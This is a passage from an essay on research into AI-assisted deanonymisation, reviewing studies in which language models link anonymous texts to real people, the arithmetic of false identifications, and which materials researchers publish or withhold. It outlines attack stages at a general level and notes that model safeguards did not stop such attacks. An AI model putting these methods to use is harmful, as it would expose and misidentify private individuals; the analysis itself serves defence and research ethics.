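The reviewers expected that the papers' authors would not learn their names, and nobody selected them for being open about their identity. The test can therefore show how recognisable people are when they believe they are anonymous, which edited public profiles cannot. But a reviewer who wants to avoid an awkward conversation has much less reason to disguise their writing than a dissident. The reviewers were also machine-learning researchers, many of whom have published extensively in a field well covered by AI models' training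 data. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* calls for tests on other groups before anyone generalises from its results, and this test's results need the same caution.

A leak of the archive could harm the reviewers, some of whom may have harshly criticised colleagues they still work with. Testing a commercial model also means sending the text to the company that runs it, so the archive is not completely closed. A table of right and wrong guesses adds to the risk because it shows which reviewers an attacker could identify. The organiser therefore cannot share the data, and outsiders cannot directly check the scoring for errors.

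### Invented people and simulated towns

Researchers who test on invented people know every answer and expose no one's private life. One of the three datasets used by Du and colleagues consisted of 300 made-up users with known ages, jobs and birthplaces. They used it to test whether a system could infer these facts from the users' comments, and it was the only dataset on which they planned to let outsiders rerun the experiments. They could not use it to test whether the system would find the right person, because the users did not exist. It also contained far less text, averaging 26 comments per user, compared with 857 posts and comments per real Reddit user.

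Wen and Li solved the first of these problems by using fictional interviews with real people. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions and linked to pages about themselves. A language model then wrote the interviews using facts from those pages, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. Thirty people who tried to tell the interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

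Although the conversations were realistic, the 822 people in them were atypical because all had sought public attention and had personal information online. The five best-performing systems each named 47% to 48% of them, while the 43 accepted matches in the real interviews amount to 3.4%. The two results came from different systems, so the choice of people cannot explain the whole gap, but Wen and Li rightly warn against treating their figures as an estimate for the general population. Three models could also name 15% to 28% of the people without searching, apparently from what they had learned in training.

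This mixture can harm the people it uses. A fictional interview attributes opinions about work and AI to a real person, who might have to explain them to an employer if the text leaked. Others can be affected too, because when a search had found the right person but the model chose another answer, the model named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. Wen and Li have released neither the interviews nor the identities, and are designing a service that would give other researchers controlled access to them.

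In *Kierston & KierstonBench*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) used census data and a map of Allentown, Pennsylvania, to simulate the city with about 125,000 invented residents. Their program first decides what each resident does during the day, then generates the phone, bank and number-plate records those activities would leave. An AI system sees only the records, while the researchers also know what each resident did. The system gains points for a right name, loses points for a wrong one, and scores zero if it abstains.

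In one task, sixteen models had to work out which resident had left a trail of locations. Five named the right person, one abstained and ten named somebody else. Five harder tasks asked who was behind a staged crime, sometimes with too little evidence to tell. No model identified a culprit, but models accused somebody in 53 of the 80 attempts. Each model tried each task only once, so the comparison between models is rough. If the residents had been real, this many false accusations would have put innocent people at risk.

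The simulated residents follow programmed rules and have never written anything online, so the town can test how well a system links records, but not how well it recognises a person's writing style or finds them on the web. The two developers released the program but withheld the records and tasks it had generated for their tests. An invented name and address might match those of a real person, who would then appear in a file about a shooting.

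### When the target has no match

In most of these tests every target has a correct match, which makes precision look better than it would in many real searches. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of targets who have a match in the candidate pool. Among those targets, T is the rate of correct matches and M is the rate of wrong guesses. Among targets without a match, F is the share for whom the system still names someone. The top of the fraction counts correct guesses, and the bottom counts all guesses.

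Suppose an employer wants to know which of 10,000 staff members post on a forum for people with gambling problems. As an illustration, let T be 0.45, M 0.02 and F 0.01, so the system names someone for only one in every hundred staff members who don't use the forum. The outcome depends on how many do:

| Share with a match (π) | Correct names | Wrong names, match exists | Wrong names, no match exists | Precision |
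|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 200 | 0 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 2,250 | 100 | 50 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 450 | 20 | 90 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 45 | 2 | 99 | 31% |

If 1% of staff use the forum, the employer correctly links 45 people to their accounts and attributes a stranger's posts to 99 people who have never used it. The system also links two forum users to the wrong account. It is as capable as in the first row, where its precision was 96%. To reach 90% precision with the same T and M, it could make only about three wrong guesses for the 9,900 people without an account. In practice, an attacker would have to demand stronger evidence for every match, which would also reduce the number of correct matches.

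Lermen and colleagues estimated that two simpler versions of their system could still find about 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had one. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only about 5,000 targets without a match. A single wrong guess among them would have meant an error rate of 0.02%, enough for wrong guesses to outnumber correct ones when matches are so rare, so the estimate is possible only if the system made no such guess at the strictest setting. But at 95% confidence, zero errors in 5,000 attempts shows only that the true error rate is below about 0.06%. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them. At an error rate of 0.06%, it would also produce about 600 wrong names, and precision would be about 1.5%. The researchers note that their results vary widely when matches are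 rare.

A larger candidate pool also makes the target harder to identify, because it contains more people who resemble them. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000.

### What a summary has to state

A reader can't interpret a recall figure without knowing where the people came from, whether they were trying to hide, and how much each had written. The summary should describe in general terms what the researchers removed from the texts, and state whether the models could have learned about the people in training. It must also state whether the system was free to abstain, and it can cover all of these points without operational detail.

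For precision, the summary should state the size of the pool and the share of targets with a match, and give T, M and F separately for the same level of caution. Readers can then put their own π into the formula. A platform might estimate that half the people an attacker searches for have an account, while a small support group might assume one in a thousand. The summary should also report the number of targets without a match next to F, because an error rate of zero is much weaker evidence after 50 attempts than after 50,000.

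If the test used volunteers or a closed archive, the summary should also say who could see the data and what happened to information about other people. The following summary of an invented study covers most of this. The researchers tested 400 forum users who had publicly given their real names, removed the names and links, and kept about 300 posts from each. They searched for matches among 50,000 candidates and included 200 more targets who had no match there. The system, which could abstain, correctly identified 45% of those with a match, misidentified 2%, and named someone for two of the 200 without one. The results probably overstate the risk to people who avoid sharing personal details.

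## Deciding whether publication does more good than harm

Li decided to publish, as did Lermen and colleagues, for much the same reasons. They argued that a capable attacker could work out the method without reading a paper, because anyone can use the models and search tools. They also argued that people who write under pseudonyms don't know they are at risk, and that withholding the results would leave them unprotected. Wen and Li argue similarly, and Desai and colleagues add that delay would not make writers any safer, because the models can already recognise them.

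### How well the argument holds up

The tools are available. Two of the five most accurate systems that Wen and Li tested used models that anyone can download and run privately, without a company's safeguards. But an attacker still has to build a working system from these models. In the matching test by Lermen and colleagues, the full system found about ten times as many accounts as its first search did alone, and someone had to design and tune the later steps. The researchers say that "any moderately sophisticated actor" could do what they did, but that description excludes most jealous former partners.

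It is also likely that capable attackers can find the method, but there is little direct evidence because attackers rarely publish. Lermen and colleagues released their paper about a month after Li's, but they did not discover the method independently. They cite Li's work and, in defending their own test on the same interviews, point out that an earlier paper had already carried out a similar attack. If every team can point to earlier work, no paper after the first will seem to add much risk, even if the papers together turn a rough idea into a reliable method.

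According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), researchers who build AI hacking tools often defend publication by saying that their prototypes are too weak for real criminals to use, a claim that recent progress has undermined. Deanonymisation researchers say instead that the ability to deanonymise people is too common for one more paper to matter. If researchers use the first argument while attacks are weak and the second once they are common, they will never find a time when withholding seems justified.

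Not publishing leaves users unprotected, but a warning helps only those who can act on it. Peer reviewers, for example, can easily avoid citing their own work. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of the others, although only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation and people who cite themselves may be better known anyway. Someone with ten years of forum posts has fewer options. A warning can also do harm. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that fear of identification could discourage people from speaking freely.

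### When true information is dangerous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of problem an information hazard, which he defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His typology describes the ways in which the common presumption that knowledge is good and should be shared can be wrong.

Three of his categories fit deanonymisation well. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Runnable attack code and files of processed profiles are data hazards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users. The model attributed at least one imitation to the target for 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments. A reader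 who had thought only of unmasking someone might now think of impersonating them.

An attention hazard arises when a publication draws attention to something people could already have known. A skilled attacker learns no new technique from the news that an AI system can unmask a forum user for a few dollars, but the news may prompt somebody to try. Desai and colleagues accept that their paper may have this effect. An ability available to everyone can still go mostly unused because few people have thought of using it, so its availability does not fully answer the worry about publication.

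### What attackers and defenders can use

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether those arguments apply to AI research.

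Shevlane and Dafoe argue that how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Releasing code mainly helps less skilled attackers, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, such as governments, who may need no help.

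Some writers argue that researchers should not justify publishing by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask which decision the whole field ought to adopt. By that standard, earlier deanonymisation papers do much less to justify publishing a new one.

The benefit to defenders depends on whether the publication tells them anything new, whether they can use it, and how many more people will start working on a solution. A solution also has to exist, and somebody has to get it to everyone who needs it.

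Software flaws do well by these standards. A company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives three conditions under which warning the company before the public works. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the company must fix it before anyone else finds it, and users must have time to install the fix before attackers can work out the flaw from it. The paper reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the model's public release.

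*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied the effects of giving a small group of large US technology firms early access to the same model. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, while the number exploited did not change.

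Locks are a harder case. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

Anonymous text is harder to protect than a building. A landlord can change the locks, but copies of a deleted post remain in archives and datasets. No central authority can protect every writer at once. Platforms can restrict bulk downloads, but each writer has to decide what to stop revealing.

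Victims also seldom learn of the attack, because reading their public posts and questioning a model does not alert them. A platform might notice mass downloading, and an AI company might notice suspicious requests, but neither can see someone running a downloaded model on an old copy of a forum. Nobody has a count of people unmasked by attackers comparable to Mosk's count of exploited software flaws, so researchers cannot easily check afterwards whether a publication did more good than harm.

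The prospects are better for text that nobody has released yet. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their fictional interviews, each of which at least one system had identified. Without further protection, the systems named the right person 75% of the time on average. Masking names, places and similar details, a common practice, reduced this to 62%, and at least one system still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. Removing passages that a small model had learned to recognise as identifying reduced average success to 35%. That is far from safe, but an organisation about to publish interviews could use the result to redact more or to cancel the release.

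Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, which could still justify publication. Deanonymisation has most of the features that worry them, unless a warning comes before the data is public.

### A rule for each component

A team can decide separately whether to publish the headline finding, the code and each other component. A simple rule is to publish a component if its expected benefit to defenders exceeds the number of successful attacks it adds multiplied by the harm of each.

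B > A × H

Publication does more good than harm if its benefit exceeds the number of attacks it adds multiplied by the average harm of each. If the benefit consists of preventing attacks that would each have done the same harm as an added one, the team only has to compare the number of attacks prevented with the number added.

Publication adds an attack only if the attack would not have happened without the published component. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of decisions about releasing AI systems, measures this part of the risk by how long withholding would delay each kind of actor. If an attacker would otherwise have gained the same ability six months later, publication is responsible for six months of that person's attacks.

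The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A team has built a system that links forum accounts to real names. It estimates the effects of two components over one year:

| | Headline finding | Runnable code |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks prevented | 120 | 20 |
| Attacks added | 30 | 400 |
| Net effect | 90 fewer attacks | 380 more attacks |
| Decision | Publish | Withhold |

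The finding leads platforms to restrict bulk downloads, which prevents 100 attacks, and more careful posting prevents another 20. The publicity also prompts 300 people to try to unmask someone with an ordinary chatbot, and 30 succeed.

The team counts only the effects that releasing the code adds once the finding is public. Defence researchers use the code to improve redaction, preventing 20 attacks. Among the people who would like to unmask forum users, 20 could already build such a system, and another 200 could run finished code but not write it. Forty of those 200 download the code and try it on 100 accounts each. One attempt in ten succeeds, so releasing the code adds 400 attacks.

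In their paper, Lermen and colleagues say that the capability is already widely available but that releasing their code would make attacks trivial. The example shows how both claims can be true, because 20 people can already build the system and the code would extend the capability to 40 others who cannot build it themselves.

Li's reasoning has a similar tension. Li uses the ease of the attack to argue both that publication adds little risk and that the prompts should stay private. The two arguments are consistent only if the method is harder to think of than to carry out, so that a general description helps few attackers and exact instructions help many.

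Desai and colleagues, by contrast, released their prompt. If a plain question to a chatbot works almost as well, publishing the exact wording enables few extra attacks and makes the result easier to check. The same rule can therefore justify releasing one study's prompt and withholding another's. Each remaining artefact needs a closer look.

In the example, the decision to withhold the code is fairly secure. Even if the team had overestimated the added attacks tenfold, releasing the code would still add 40 attacks and prevent only 20. But if a new consumer product would give the same 40 people the same ability within two weeks, releasing the code would add only about 15 attacks, and the team should release it.

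Whether to publish the finding depends more on how much harm each attack does. Suppose the platforms' restrictions mostly stop advertisers, while the publicity mostly attracts stalkers, whose attacks do five times as much harm. The 30 added attacks would then do as much harm as 150 attacks by advertisers, which is more than the restrictions avert by preventing 120. The table also leaves out false identifications. If 90% of the names the code produced were correct, it would produce about 44 wrong names along with the 400 correct ones.

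In practice, teams do not know these numbers, so a precise total would be misleading. The rule is still useful because it makes a team state who would gain the ability to deanonymise people, for how long, and what defenders would do with the same material. A team that argues only that the models are already available has not answered any of these questions.

### The case for full openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* why security researchers distrust secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it, so others can still find it if the attack is kept secret, and users are left with a false sense of safety. Publishing the attack also teaches designers what to avoid. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) also stresses that researchers need to find weaknesses in anonymised data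 before bad actors do.

Wen and Li's work on deanonymisation gives this argument some support, because material from the attack directly improved a defence. Their small model used records of what the attacking systems had searched for and found to learn which passages to remove. Open code could also help defenders with little money or expertise, such as a charity that wants to test interviews with abuse survivors before publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that leaving out code makes a paper harder for less skilled defenders to apply, as well as for less skilled attackers.

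Defenders can identify themselves and ask for the material, so controlled access is possible. The charity could also have someone else run the test. Wen and Li developed their defence without releasing the interviews or the answers. Hall and colleagues do not demand disclosure of every detail, and they note that security researchers generally prefer graded disclosure to immediate full disclosure.

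The argument for publishing attack procedures rests on a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Engineers can follow this advice by designing a better cipher. But nobody can redesign old forum posts, which have only been protected by the practical difficulty of tracing them to the people who wrote them. Withholding the procedure will still leave some honest defenders without it, because they are refused access or never ask.

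### The case for silence

Publication often harms different people from those it helps. If a reader unmasks a dissident next month, stricter platform rules next year will not help that dissident. Since nobody can undo the identification, even a small increase in attacks may outweigh the benefit of a warning that many users cannot act on.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that even a paper without code often leads others to make its method easier to use. A cautious researcher might therefore tell only the platforms and AI companies, which can restrict access without giving attackers the idea.

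A private warning cannot reach the people most at risk, because nobody knows who they are, so a researcher has to warn them publicly. Private warnings also leave companies to decide what to do, and they may disagree about the danger. Li told Anthropic about the results one day after the company released the interviews and suggested taking them down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to publication. By January 8, 2026, it had clarified its description of that consent but taken no further action.

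The case against publishing was stronger before the first papers appeared. Technology outlets in several languages have since reported that AI can identify people from scattered traces, so few attackers will get the idea from another headline, and few people will first learn of the risk from one. A new paper therefore needs to offer defenders something more specific, such as which kinds of writing carry the most risk or which redaction methods fail.

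### Who makes the decision

Researchers who estimate the risk of their own paper also stand to gain from publishing it. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (2018), a case study of a research contest that used survey data about American families, listed privacy researchers among the threats to the data. It stressed that they mean well, but noted that they have the skill to re-identify people and an incentive to publicise doing so. They also need a novel method to get published, so they may ignore the datasets that are easiest to attack.

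*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* recommends that conferences judge attack papers mainly on novelty and academic interest, even if the attacks do not seem very risky in practice. This keeps honest researchers looking for weaknesses, but it also rewards them for inventing attacks that defenders may have no use for.

Li, Lermen and colleagues, Wen and Li, and Desai and colleagues all judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because a team that reached the opposite conclusion would probably not have published a paper. Suppose ten teams independently discover something that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 89%, and the other teams' caution makes little difference once that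 happens.

All four teams withheld some material, which suggests they were not simply trying to publish as much as possible. But withholding can also benefit researchers by making their mistakes harder to find. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information could become a cover for selective secrecy. It proposes that a committee review each decision to withhold material. The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. The public would learn that a restriction exists and the basic reason for it.

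The committee proposed for reviewing decisions to withhold could also review plans to release a component. Release needs at least as much scrutiny because, unlike withholding, it cannot be reversed once others have copied the code. The team could give the committee its estimates of how many attacks the release would add and how many it would prevent, and the outside members could challenge whichever assumption the result depends on.

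## Choosing what to publish and what to withhold

A deanonymisation test produces about thirteen kinds of material, and researchers can weigh the benefit and harm of publishing each one separately. They are, from least to most operational, the finding, the threat model, the test design, the aggregate results, the costs, the error analysis, the general stages of the attack, worked examples, prompts, tool settings, code, processed data and names. This order usually holds, but a prompt that is only a plain question may be harmless, and a short outline of an unusual attack may reveal the one idea that makes it work.

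### From the finding to the error analysis

A paper might find that an AI system can match forum accounts to professional profiles for a few dollars each. Users and platforms learn from this finding that they are at risk, while attackers gain at most the idea of trying. Nothing can replace the finding, because users and platforms can't be warned without it. The finding also reaches far more people than the rest of a paper does. For example, Libnanews' *IA et anonymat* (2026), a Lebanese news report on Wen and Li's 822 fictional interviews, is available in at least nine languages.

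The threat model describes what the attacker wants and knows at the start. Lermen and colleagues consider someone who wants the name behind an account, a stalker looking for a known victim's secret account, and someone linking one person's accounts across several sites. A woman hiding from a former partner can see from this that leaving her name out of her posts is not enough, since the partner already knows her name and will search for posts that match her habits. Attackers learn little from the threat model because they already know what they want. If a motive might give people ideas, researchers can describe what the attacker starts with and leave the purpose general.

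The test design covers who took part, how the researchers knew the right answers and what they removed from the texts. Readers need it to judge whether the test was too easy. Much of it doesn't help an attacker, because some of the work is needed only for the test. Lermen and colleagues list the kinds of detail they deleted from the Hacker News profiles they used, and refer readers to an appendix for more. They point out that a real attacker would skip this step, because the targets have already left out their own names.

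Naming the source of the texts needs more care. Li had to name Anthropic's interviews because the warning was about that dataset, but attackers could then also learn where to find 125 scientists worth trying to identify. If the warning does not depend on the source, a paper can use a general description such as "a technology forum with about 90,000 active users".

Aggregate results, such as precision and recall, show how large the risk is, but they also help attackers judge whether an attempt is worthwhile. Overall scores are rarely a problem, but comparisons between versions of a system can be. Lermen and colleagues published results with and without particular stages, which lets other scientists see where the improvement came from but also shows attackers where to focus. A team worried about this could publish only the complete system's score.

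Results for small groups can also expose individuals. Desai and colleagues tested private peer reviews from six contributors. They give the initials of four contributors and a separate result for the two most senior. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised those two in 66% of their ordinary reviews, compared with 23% for the other four. A reader could probably work out who the two are. All six had volunteered, so the harm is small, but the same breakdown for strangers would help an attacker choose whom to try first. Merging small groups in the published results removes this problem.

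Researchers should also report results in units that readers can apply to themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 31% of the Reddit comments. The comments came from 860 users, and the model identified 26% of those users at least once. A person wondering about their own account needs both figures.

Regulators and platforms can use the cost of an attack to estimate how many people an attacker could afford to target. Publishing the cost also gives attackers a budget, though anyone who knows commercial model prices could make a fair guess. Lermen and colleagues put the total cost of their web-searching experiments at less than $2,000. An itemised bill would reveal more, because it could show which model did which job and how many attempts each job took. Evaluators can instead publish a rounded cost per person, with the time and skill involved.

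Error analysis examines where a system fails and why. Desai and colleagues sorted the reasons models gave for their answers by topic. On 5,000 of the ICML reviews, Fable was more often right when it cited technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often right when it discussed a review's layout and form (a correlation of −0.36). Reviewers learn from this that their arguments identify them more than their formatting does. But an attacker learns which answers to trust, and could use a detailed list of failures to work out what to fix. A team can report which kinds of writing exposed people and withhold the fixes.

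### The stages of the attack

An outline of the attack's stages lets readers judge whether the reported score is plausible. It also shows defenders where they might interrupt the attack. For instance, if the attack needs a large pool of candidate profiles, a platform can make profiles harder to download in bulk.

Among attackers, an outline most helps those in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could apply the method but not discover it.

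Papers vary a lot in how much detail they give. Li describes two steps in one paragraph and withholds the details of how to apply them at scale. Lermen and colleagues divide their matching system into four stages, draw a diagram of them and explain how a language model improves on the Netflix method at each one. They included this detail because they wanted to measure what each stage contributed. But a competent programmer could rebuild a good part of the system from the description, much as they could with the Netflix study, so withholding the code protects less than it may seem to.

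A team that wants to reveal less can say only that its system collects clues, looks for candidates and checks the most likely ones. Readers then learn roughly what kind of attack it is but not how the system carries out each step, which is what takes an attacker time to work out.

### Worked examples and altered details

A worked example traces one person's anonymous text to their name. Readers grasp the danger much faster from this than from a recall figure. But the example can harm that person and show how the attack works.

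Lermen and colleagues illustrate their attack on the Anthropic interviews with a single transcript, and note that they altered details to protect the scientist. The example of the woman with the beehives could be altered in a similar way. Her night shifts at the hospital become a man's night shifts at a bakery in an unnamed inland town of the same size, her bees become canaries, and her twins become a son who has just left home. If the new details are as common as the old ones, the same arithmetic still leaves about three people. The reader still learns how a few details narrow a search, but searching for the baker will not lead to the hospital worker.

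Changing only the town would have sent strangers to the wrong place, but her colleague who knows about the bees and the twins would still have recognised her. The altered details should also be about as rare as the real ones, or the example will make identification look easier or harder than it was. The example should also leave the town unnamed, because a real baker with canaries might live in whichever town it named, and readers could accuse him of writing her posts.

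Altering an example is harder if the original text is public. A reader who wants to trace a scientist in the Anthropic interviews has only 125 transcripts to search. Suppose three true details survive the alteration, and each fits one transcript in five. If the details are unrelated, 25 transcripts fit the first, five fit the first two, and on average one fits all three. The reader then has the original transcript and knows from the paper that it can be traced to a real person. The researchers have to check the altered example against every transcript, not only against a search engine.

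Even an example with no names can be recognisable to people who know the subject. 爱范儿 names no one when it retells the story of the man whose two relationships overlapped, but either partner may recognise him if they know that he volunteered for a study by Paleka and colleagues.

Desai and colleagues avoided the problem by using signed texts. One was a short story that Joyce Carol Oates published in *The New Yorker* in September 2026. Fable named her with 93% confidence, citing "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter". Nobody lost any privacy, but a celebrated novelist is much easier to recognise than most people. Li published no worked example and instead described the kinds of harm the scientists could suffer.

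Changing details in an example, such as the scientist's field, protects the subject but doesn't hide the procedure if the example also shows what the system searched for and in what order. A team has to edit the identifying details and the search steps separately.

### From prompts to names

If researchers publish the prompt, the exact instruction they gave the model, outsiders can check whether it accidentally gave away the answer or pressed the model to guess when it would have abstained. But an attacker can also copy it. A team that withholds the prompt can instead list what information the model received, whether it could abstain and what it had to return.

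Tool settings include the models and search tools a system used, the job each one did and the limits on them. Finding settings that work often takes weeks of trial and error, and publishing them would spare an attacker that work. Readers mostly need to know what class of tools the attack requires. Paleka and colleagues write that their agent used "only sources that anyone can query online", which is enough to show that an attacker would not need access to a police database.

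A study's full code combines the stages, prompts and settings in a form that even an unskilled attacker can run. But the code that compares guesses with the right answers and calculates precision cannot identify anyone. A team can release this scoring code with a set of invented guesses to run it on, so that other researchers can check it for mistakes.

Security researchers also publish some parts of an evaluation and withhold others. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), a comparison of AI hacking agents, withholds its full prompts, tools and raw logs. It reports statistical specifications and the limits of the evaluation, and includes a verification note with identifiers for selected runs and hashes (short codes calculated from a file, which change if the file is altered). The agents attacked only isolated test systems that the evaluators owned, whereas a deanonymisation team's logs contain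 searches for real people, so the team has stronger grounds for keeping them private.

Processed data are the texts after the system has extracted the clues about each person. Releasing them lets other researchers check for real names left in by mistake, but also gives an attacker a ready list of targets. Invented profiles can show the format instead. Evaluators can publish a table for further statistical analysis if it records only whether each answer was right, wrong or an abstention, its row numbers are random, and any description of the people is broad.

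*TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in online medical consultations, follows a similar policy. Its planned public release leaves out a set of real consultations, even though the researchers had removed the patients' identifying details. According to the paper, restricting access reduces the risk of re-identification but does not eliminate it, particularly for rare conditions, clinical images and details gathered over time. The risk from details gathered over time is especially high for long forum histories.

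Readers can understand the risk from the number of correct and incorrect identifications, without seeing the names in either group. A paper can also reveal names indirectly. If Li had cited the publications that matched the interviews, the reference list would have identified some of the scientists.

### What four teams released

The four teams made similar decisions about personal data but very different ones about procedure. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues withheld their agent's implementation because of the risk of misuse.

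| | Li | Lermen and colleagues | Desai and colleagues | Paleka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Results and costs** | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| **Account of the method** | Two-step outline | Four stages, described at length | Complete | General account, with some techniques named |
| **Examples** | None | Interview with altered details | Signed texts by named authors | Volunteers' secrets, without names |
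| **Prompts, settings and code** | Code, detailed prompts and scaling details withheld | Web-searching agent, its prompts and settings, and matching code withheld | Prompts and code published | Agent's implementation withheld |
| **Personal data** | Identities withheld | Processed datasets withheld | Guesses about authors and private data withheld | Volunteers read their own dossiers |

Lermen and colleagues write that they followed Li in describing their web-searching attack only at a high level. A field can form habits this way, as each team follows the last paper. The practice suits these two studies because their methods are alike, but it would have made little sense for Desai and colleagues.

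### When the attack is a single question

Desai and colleagues could hardly have described their test without revealing the method, because they simply asked a model who wrote a text, and even a non-operational summary has to include that. Withholding the prompt would have hidden only its wording and the layout of the answer.

The prompt's wording may still matter a little. In a related test, models judged whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas in a text. One change to the prompt raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on texts an AI had written from a person's ideas. If a similar change helps models name authors, the published prompt gives attackers a small advantage over writing their own. The published code mainly saves time, which matters to someone questioning a model about thousands of texts.

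The team protected the people in its test by keeping the ICML reviews and its guesses about individual authors private. It sent AI companies the text of each review without the reviewer's name, email address or ID. The team kept the key linking reviews to reviewers and did the scoring itself.

For most purposes, withholding the reviews protects the reviewers better than withholding the prompt would have, since nobody can ask a model who wrote a review they don't have. But the people whose papers were reviewed do have the reviews, and they are the most likely to resent a harsh one. Reddit users have even less protection, because anyone can copy a public comment and ask a model who wrote it, whatever the researchers withhold.

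### How harmless disclosures add up

A team may decide correctly on each artefact and still publish a usable method, because an attacker can combine the published artefacts. Suppose an attack depends on four design choices with five plausible options each, and works only with the right combination. An attacker who starts from nothing has 625 combinations to try. At an hour each, trying them all would take nearly 16 weeks of full-time work.

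Suppose a researcher mentions one of the right choices in a talk, which leaves 125 combinations. An itemised bill in the appendix reveals another and leaves 25. A screenshot in a blog post reveals a third and leaves five, which the attacker can try in less than a day. Any one of these disclosures alone would have left about three weeks' work and might reasonably have seemed harmless.

The saving is much smaller if the attacker can improve each choice separately. The attacker would then have only 20 options to test at the start, which is two and a half days' work, and hiding any of them would achieve little. A team usually knows which case it is in because it remembers how long the tuning took.

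Disclosures also accumulate across papers. Li mentions in general terms why the safeguards of AI models did not stop the attack but withholds the steps, and Lermen and colleagues summarise the same point in their paper. In their abstract, Paleka and colleagues name two techniques that their agent used besides ordinary web search. Specialists may have known both already, but any reader can now learn that these techniques helped uncover facts about real people. Desai and colleagues warn that combining their simple approach with web access and the cross-platform matching of Lermen and colleagues would make anonymity harder to keep.

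Before publishing, researchers can test how much of the attack their materials reveal by giving one person everything they plan to release, including the appendix, slides, press material and code repository, and asking that person to reconstruct as much of it as possible. Someone outside the team is a better choice, because team members already know the method and will struggle to tell what they learned from the documents. The reader should also have the earlier papers, because an attacker will have access to them.

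### STREAM, a standard from chemical and biological testing

People who test whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons have a similar problem, because a good test question may itself contain dangerous knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then proposed a reporting standard for these tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is meant for the reports that developers publish about their models and includes a three-page template.

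The standard covers how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's best performance, how the model scored, how people or other systems did on the same test, and how the developer interpreted the results. Most of this applies to privacy with little change.

A deanonymisation team can link its evaluation to a threat by stating in advance which result would change a decision. For example, a platform might commit to ending bulk downloads if a system identifies more than 5% of its users at 90% precision. Readers can then see that the platform did not choose the threshold to suit the result. They also need to know how many people were in the test, where the correct answers came from, the rule for accepting a match, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. A comparison with human investigators shows whether AI has made the attack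 cheaper or only automated it.

The account of elicitation, or how testers drew out a model's best performance, is the hardest item to transfer. In a multi-stage deanonymisation test, it largely consists of the prompts and settings that the team wants to withhold. But readers still need to know whether the researchers made a serious effort, since a low score after an afternoon's work is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The team can report how many weeks it spent on tuning, whether the models had web access, and how often they refused, without describing what worked.

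A privacy test also needs to cover things that a chemistry test doesn't, for example how often the model gives a wrong name and how people's data is handled. The rate of wrong names matters because, unlike a wrong answer to a virology question, a wrong name may hurt someone by sending a stalker to a stranger's home.

### A model summary

The following summary describes an invented study.

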